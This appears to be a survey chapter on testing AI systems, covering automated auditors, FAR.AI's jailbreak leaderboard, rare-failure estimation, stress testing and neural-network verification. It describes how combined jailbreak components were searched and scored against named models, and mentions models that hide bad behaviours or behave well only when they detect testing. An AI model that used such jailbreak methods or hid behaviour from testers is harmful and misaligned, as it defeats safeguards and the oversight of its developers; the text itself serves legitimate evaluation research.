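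The research organisation Transluce trains its auditors instead of only giving them instructions. Its "investigator agents" receive a description of a behaviour and learn to write prompts that produce it in a particular target model. Training runs in rounds, with a penalty for repeating strategies found in earlier rounds. This penalty is similar to the novelty reward that Hong and colleagues used.

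An auditor that invents the whole scenario can still produce contrived situations and contradict itself. To avoid these problems, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue the transcript of a real, harmless coding session. This makes the opening realistic, but the method only covers kinds of work for which researchers have transcripts.

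An audit can also make the target look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors either refuse to play a malicious user with catastrophic aims or fail to get the target to carry out the harm. ANCHOR's own auditors play such a user and test complete agents rather than models on their own.

To check whether an audit works, researchers can train a model to have a hidden bad behaviour and see whether the audit exposes it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques in this way. In its Petri test, an auditor held three conversations of up to 15 turns for each of 106 seeds. A judge picked out the 50 strangest or most concerning of the roughly 318 transcripts, and another agent could read these to work out what was wrong with the model. The audit can therefore fail if the auditor never triggers the behaviour, the judge discards the transcript that shows it, or the agent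 misreads the evidence. Finding a planted behaviour also doesn't prove that the audit would find one that arose by accident, which may be harder to detect.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of how well leading models resist jailbreaks in areas where misuse could be catastrophic. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), companies had usually compared a new model's safeguards only with their own earlier models', so outsiders could not tell which company's safeguards were stronger.

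In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red teamer had chosen. The tests used 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that were harmful in themselves, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

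Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each one had to pass three stages in a given area:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 others.
3. It finally had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the area.

Timm and colleagues called a combination that passed all three stages in at least one area a universal jailbreak.

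| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Random search was still a good guide to where each model was weak. Across the five areas for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93.

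The $58 is the average amount spent on random search against Grok 4.5 for each universal jailbreak found. FAR.AI's announcement says this sum bought an attack that worked in every area. But under the technical report's definition, a universal jailbreak has to work in only one area, and random search found no universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after confirming that it is reliable. The estimate gives less weight to near-copies of a jailbreak than to separate discoveries, because a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is easier to break than one with ten versions of the same weakness. Outside biology, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. The ranking stayed the same under every variation the researchers tried.

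The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. An attacker drawing from the same collection should then expect to try more than 300 to find one that works. The bound depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound for biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure does not show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure, or that $14,200 would be enough to break either.

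These figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out wages and the risk that a company notices the attempts and closes the account. An expert could jailbreak Grok or Gemini for much less than the random-search price. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbreak may have produced instructions that would not work.

The automated judge probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. On 600 answers labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the acceptable ones and missed 23.6% of the failures. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, just above the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 failures, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and would usually not count as universal.

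This could help explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations produced ten such jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The labelled sample is also small, and its labellers were experts in red teaming rather than biology.

The judge's misses are unlikely to explain the large gap between the models. A more serious limitation is that the leaderboard's first edition omits the last step of the loop, since none of its attacks changes in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive searches because they would have cost too much at this scale, but say they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored zero without being tested against the attacks most likely to succeed against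 them.

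## Estimating how often rare failures happen

A red team that finds one failure has shown that a system can fail, but not how often it will. The lamp shop's testers know that the model sometimes grants an undeserved refund to someone who tells the regional-manager story. To budget for its losses, the shop also needs to know how often real customers will try that story and how often the model will fail in other ways.

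A failure rate depends on where the inputs come from. The same model might pay one wrong refund per million conversations with ordinary customers and one per twenty with fraudsters. A search for failures deliberately picks unusual inputs, so the share of its attempts that succeed is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### The 3/n rule

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to run the system on ordinary inputs and count the failures. Suppose $n$ independent tests produce none. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of this happening is $(1-r)^n$. We can work out the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

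$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The figure of 3 in 1,000 for FAR.AI's random jailbreaks came from this bound.

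To show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. At one test per second, that would take about 95 years. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which a single crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the carmaker would need 300 million test miles without a crash. If its engineers changed the software during testing, the miles driven before the change would be evidence only about the old version.

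The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent, so a million near-copies of one conversation do not count as a million tests.

Estimating the rate takes even more tests than bounding it. The typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of failures seen, so reducing the error to 10% requires seeing about 100 failures. If failures occur once in a million uses, that takes about 100 million tests.

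### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce this number enormously. Testers concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correct for having chosen them:

1. Choose a distribution $q$ that produces suspicious inputs more often than the ordinary distribution $p$ does.
2. Draw $n$ inputs from $q$ and run the system on each.
3. Give each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, which compares how often its input $x$ would turn up in ordinary use and in the tests.
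4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by $n$.

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the lamp shop's model fails once in a million ordinary conversations but once in ten under the chosen distribution. If all the failing conversations have become 100,000 times as common, each failure carries a weight of 0.00001. A run of 1,000 tests produces about 100 failures, and the estimate is

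$$\frac{100 \times 0.00001}{1{,}000} = 0.000001$$

The shop has measured a rate of one in a million with only 1,000 tests, and its typical error is about 10%.

But suppose the chosen conversations all feature customers who lie, and the model also fails with honest customers who mention two orders at once. If the failures with honest customers occur four times per million ordinary conversations, the true total is five per million. A distribution that never produces such customers will still give an estimate of about one per million, however many tests the shop runs. Repeated runs will agree closely, so the testers won't be able to tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

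A distribution that produces the honest failures very rarely is not much better. If they turn up once in 100,000 tests, each has a weight of $0.000004/0.00001 = 0.4$. About 99 out of 100 runs of 1,000 tests will contain none of them and give an estimate near one in a million. The remaining run will probably contain one and give an estimate of about 0.0004, which is 80 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but the estimate from almost any single run is badly wrong.

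### DeepMind's failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues chose their tests using the failure-predicting network that was used for some of DeepMind's 2019 results. Its predictions took far less computation than running the agent.

Training the predictor was difficult because good agents rarely fail, which leaves few failures to learn from. One agent controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical version fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers instead trained the predictor on existing records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They assumed the finished agent would fail in similar situations, only less often.

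To find a failure, they drew many random starting situations, ran the agent on the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling and chose each situation with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure. A situation with a 1% chance of failure therefore gets ten times as much extra testing as one with a 0.01% chance, rather than 100 times as much. If the predictions are accurate, this choice gives the smallest random error. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided that the predictor never rules out a situation that can cause failure.

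The second agent drove a simulated car around random tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the number of episodes each task required. The first two rows show the median across five agents, and the last two show the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% reliability.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
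|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate of falls | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every common kind of failure. Still, the predictor made it practical to estimate the failure rate on the standing task, which would otherwise have taken more episodes than training the agent.

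The researchers also tried restarting agents from situations that had caused failures in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five standing agents. That agent had learned to handle the situations where it used to fail, but could still fall in new ones.

A finished agent might also develop a weakness that its earlier versions never had, and the predictor could miss it. As a partial safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random tests' results if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it won't help if the missed failures are too rare for random tests to find.

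### The likeliest path to a collision

Engineers also want to know which failures deserve attention first. In a simulator, a search can nearly always cause a crash by making another car swerve at the last moment, but this may reveal little about the system's design. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

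$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is a failure}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$, and $x_t$ is a chance event such as a pilot starting to turn.

They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. A reinforcement-learning program controlled the chance events. At each step its reward was the logarithm of the event's probability, so less likely events lowered its score more. It earned a bonus for a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Otherwise, the farther apart the aircraft had stayed, the more points it lost. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the highest-scoring sequence of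 events is the most likely one that leads to a near mid-air collision.

The program found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to react, so the pilot began climbing while below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and the system told all of them to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

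The 18% is not a collision rate, because the program searched for collisions from starting positions that were already dangerous. The rates came from much larger random simulations. In one set of about 75 million encounters, the chance of a near collision was 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X, compared with 4.4 per 10,000 with the older system, TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, in a second search, 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X sometimes warned pilots later, which reduced unnecessary alerts but left less time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

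The ranking of failures depends on the simulator's model of how pilots behave. Lee and colleagues thought sudden, aggressive manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found more probable failures by using a search based on deep reinforcement learning.

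### Forecasting from the tail of a sample

A language model can give a different answer each time, so a prompt that it refused once may still work on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a certain behaviour. This probability can show that one prompt is much closer to working than another, even if the model refuses both.

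One method uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how often the worst prompt in a much larger set would produce the bad behaviour. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred produces it once in $10^8$ tries, and the worst in a typical thousand once in $10^4$. If the exponent, which has halved from 8 to 4, keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. The developer can make this prediction even though no prompt in the small test produced the behaviour.

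In practice, the researchers converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score follows a nearly straight line at the top end. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

$\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ describe the line.

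Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

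Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

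Many prompts that are each unlikely to cause a failure can also add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%.

The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who learn from the model's answers. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

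### Low-probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied a harder version of the problem, in which testers may never see the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token next, and the correct answers were known.

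The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling used gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, while another changed whole inputs step by step and could discover useful combinations of tokens.
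- Activation extrapolation used the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. The testers recorded these on ordinary inputs, then estimated how often more extreme values would occur.

The better of the two extrapolation methods split each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, both are unusual once in 100 million inputs, and the testers can calculate this rate without ever observing the event. If the two parts tend to be unusual together, the estimate will be too low.

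Importance sampling did best overall. The version that adjusted each position separately was better on smaller models, and the version that found combinations was better on larger ones. Recombining activations came next, and the simplest extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

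In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this weakness mattered on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many typical sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then makes slightly varied copies of the survivors and repeats the selection with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

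The best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalised. When the penalties were roughly equal, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer this bias, but it could also lead a company to spend money on failures that hardly ever happen.

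The new method still relies on a simplified description of which activations are typical, and this caused some severe underestimates. The benchmark's answers are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

Other work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts draw a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method steers the model towards such answers, corrects for this with importance sampling, and needs about 5% as many samples as ordinary testing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but regularly shift sampling towards partly written answers that look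 more likely to become harmful.

All such methods need a guide to which partial answers are likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would give the exact chance of this for each partial answer. Before the first word is written, that chance is the probability the testers are trying to estimate. Training a guide from examples is also difficult when the examples are so rare, a problem DeepMind avoided by learning from weaker agents.

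These methods are still far from being a practical way to test advanced AI systems. The Alignment Research Center's benchmark covers single tokens produced by tiny models, whereas a dangerous act may take an agent hundreds of steps. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Who can use a failure rate

Reliability engineers need a failure rate because they can multiply it by the amount of use to get the expected number of failures. If a fleet of delivery robots makes a million trips a day and causes one serious accident per billion trips, the operator should expect an accident about every 1,000 days. The operator can compare that figure with a legal limit, or use it to decide whether a better brake is worth the cost.

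Such a figure is less useful to a security team facing a persistent attacker. Suppose a chatbot reveals private data only after a strange phrase that honest customers type once in a billion messages. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time, so the worst-case loss matters more than the average. A success rate for attacks can still help the team estimate the resources an attacker needs, as FAR.AI's did, but it may become outdated once somebody publishes a better attack.

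Alignment researchers want estimates for failures that nobody has seen, partly because some might be unacceptable even once. Wu and Hilton add that conditions may change after training so that a rare failure becomes common. They also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. To test such a model, testers could try to define a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to every situation the model might meet in real use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic act on that distribution. An estimate well above zero would warn them of the danger even if they hadn't found an input that triggers it.

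This would require a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. It would also require a distribution that includes the trigger, which nobody knows how to guarantee for an advanced system.

Developers could also use a good estimate to repair the model, by training it to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failures found. With activation extrapolation, developers might be able to make a failure less likely without having an example of it, although Wu and Hilton did not test this.

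## Proving that a failure cannot occur

A network that passes three billion tests could still fail on an input that wasn't tested. Verification calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a set. If all outputs within those limits satisfy the specification, no input in the set can cause a failure.

Suppose high outputs are dangerous. For a set of inputs $S$, a verifier looks for a number $U$ such that

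$$f(x) \le U \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

A gradient attack approaches the same maximum from below.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always answered "don't know" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it.

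### Bounds on a small network

A very small network can show how the calculation works. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the specification says that the output $y$ must never exceed 1.5. Interval bound propagation follows the range of possible values through the network:

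1. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is more than 1.5, so it proves nothing. But $y$ is the difference between the two inputs, so it can never exceed 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the hidden units separately. They can't both equal 1, because $a$ would have to be greater than $b$ and $b$ greater than $a$.

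The method works the same way on larger networks. If a layer's inputs lie within distances $r$ of central values $c$, and the layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds constants $d$, its outputs lie within $r'$ of $c'$:

$$c' = Wc + d, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here $|W|$ is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. The calculation takes only about twice as long as running the network, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

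We can tighten the bound by considering two cases:

- If $a \ge b$, then $b-a$ is never positive, so $h_2=0$ and $y=a-b\le 1$.
- If $a < b$, then $a-b$ is negative, so $h_1=0$ and $y=b-a\le 1$.

One of these cases must hold, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the network meets its specification. Branch-and-bound applies this idea automatically:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bound is too loose, search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
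3. Otherwise split the set in two, for example by whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or a negative number.
4. Repeat for each part until every part has a proof.

Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

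Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both hidden units gives

$$y \le \frac{a-b+1}{2}+\frac{b-a+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel, which proves the tight bound without any splitting. The leading verifiers combine linear bounds like these with branch-and-bound.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

An early success came from aviation. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. It originally relied on a table of more than two gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

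Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between them and their speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The best advice has the lowest score.

Simulations had already covered 1.5 million encounters, but they could not rule out errors between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore looked for proofs. They showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate some constraints, including those that describe the ReLUs, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases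 only after repairing it five times. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split.

They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
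| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

One of the proofs for a single network took 50 hours.

The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the specification rather than the networks. The refutation in the last row exposed a real fault. After a "weak left", with plenty of vertical separation, the network should have either repeated that advice or given the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, contradicting the original table. Simulations had also shown this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

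Reluplex could also prove that small changes to an input would not alter the advice. The time needed depended heavily on the size of the change. For one input, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, while one for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, but this applies to the algorithm, not to the program Katz and colleagues ran. The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they could not guarantee that it was sound. Their proofs also cover only the advice the networks give. Proving that following this advice prevents collisions would require a model of how the aircraft move.

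### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. Most sets of questions had a total time limit of six hours or less. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

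The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94%. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
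| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Two other tools also settled every ACAS Xu question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves a very small set of inputs to cover. The vision transformers were much smaller, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer questions also excluded images that were easy to verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. Transformers are the basis of today's language models, but the ones tested here had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

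Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions. This result is hard to check because the known counterexamples had been removed, so a tool that wrongly reported everything as safe would probably get full marks. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, so its result deserves some caution.

Soundness was a wider problem. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

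### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for much larger networks because it never examines the layers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It builds a new classifier around an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

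A slightly altered image produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change much. If the winning label has a probability $p$ of more than one half, no alteration smaller than the certified radius can change the answer:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used an equivalent formula, with the same noise $\sigma$ and bell-curve function $\Phi^{-1}$, to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance to any change of label, whichever network is smoothed.

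If $\sigma=0.25$ and 99% of noisy copies get the same label, the radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$ in straight-line distance. Within that radius, an attacker who spread the change evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could alter each by only about 2.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, which may still have adversarial examples within that distance.

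The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows $p$ exactly. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. The $3/n$ rule then gives 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.997, which corresponds to a radius of about $2.75\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the radius is about $4.0\sigma$, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by less than 50%.

Some certificates will be false because of unlucky samples. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence, so about ten in every 10,000 certificates could be false. On ImageNet, they certified a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the network needs to recognise the image.

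### Training for tighter bounds

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, as the DeepMind group did in 2019. This method, called certified training, adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss that the interval bounds allow. Kohli and colleagues explain that it works if the bound is quick to calculate and has a usable gradient with respect to the weights. A network can learn weights that keep interval bounds fairly tight, although researchers had expected the bounds to be too loose for certified training.

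The small network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Its interval bound is 2 although its true maximum is 1, so the training penalises an output the network can never produce. Training could lower the bound to 1 by halving both hidden units' contributions to the output. But if the network was meant to calculate the difference between $a$ and $b$, nearly all its answers would then be wrong.

Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a method that balances interval bounds against performance under attack. For four of them, the results were:

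| Images and network | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Proved accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier showed that no permitted change could cause an error. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower proved accuracy than the standard one, but this may only reflect the time limit. Its true worst-case accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network.

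With perturbations limited to 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy under attack of 73.71%. The certified network had 57.19% and 35.49%. Part of this gap comes from differences in design and training data rather than from certified training itself. A stronger attack could lower the leaderboard network's 73.71%, but no attack within the limit could take the certified network below 35.49% on the same images, provided the verifier is sound. A company would have to value that guarantee very highly to accept a classifier that gets more than four in ten ordinary images wrong.

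### Guaranteed safe AI

None of these methods comes close to proving that a large language model is harmless. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 had 280 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as VGG-16. Its users can also type anything, so a guarantee for small changes to one prompt would cover very few of the possible inputs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose attaching the guarantee to a whole system, which may contain other software and hardware as well as the AI. Their approach has three parts:

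- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is right

For example, an AI system might propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power stations and cables, and the specification would limit how far the grid's frequency may drift. Engineers would use the plan only if the verifier could show that it keeps the frequency within that limit. The verifier could do this without analysing the AI system that wrote the plan.

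Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

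Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification, because harm to a person is harder to define than a grid's frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and suggest using definitions suited to a particular setting, or several specifications at once in case one is wrong. This may work for a grid or a medical device, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that gives personal advice to millions of people.

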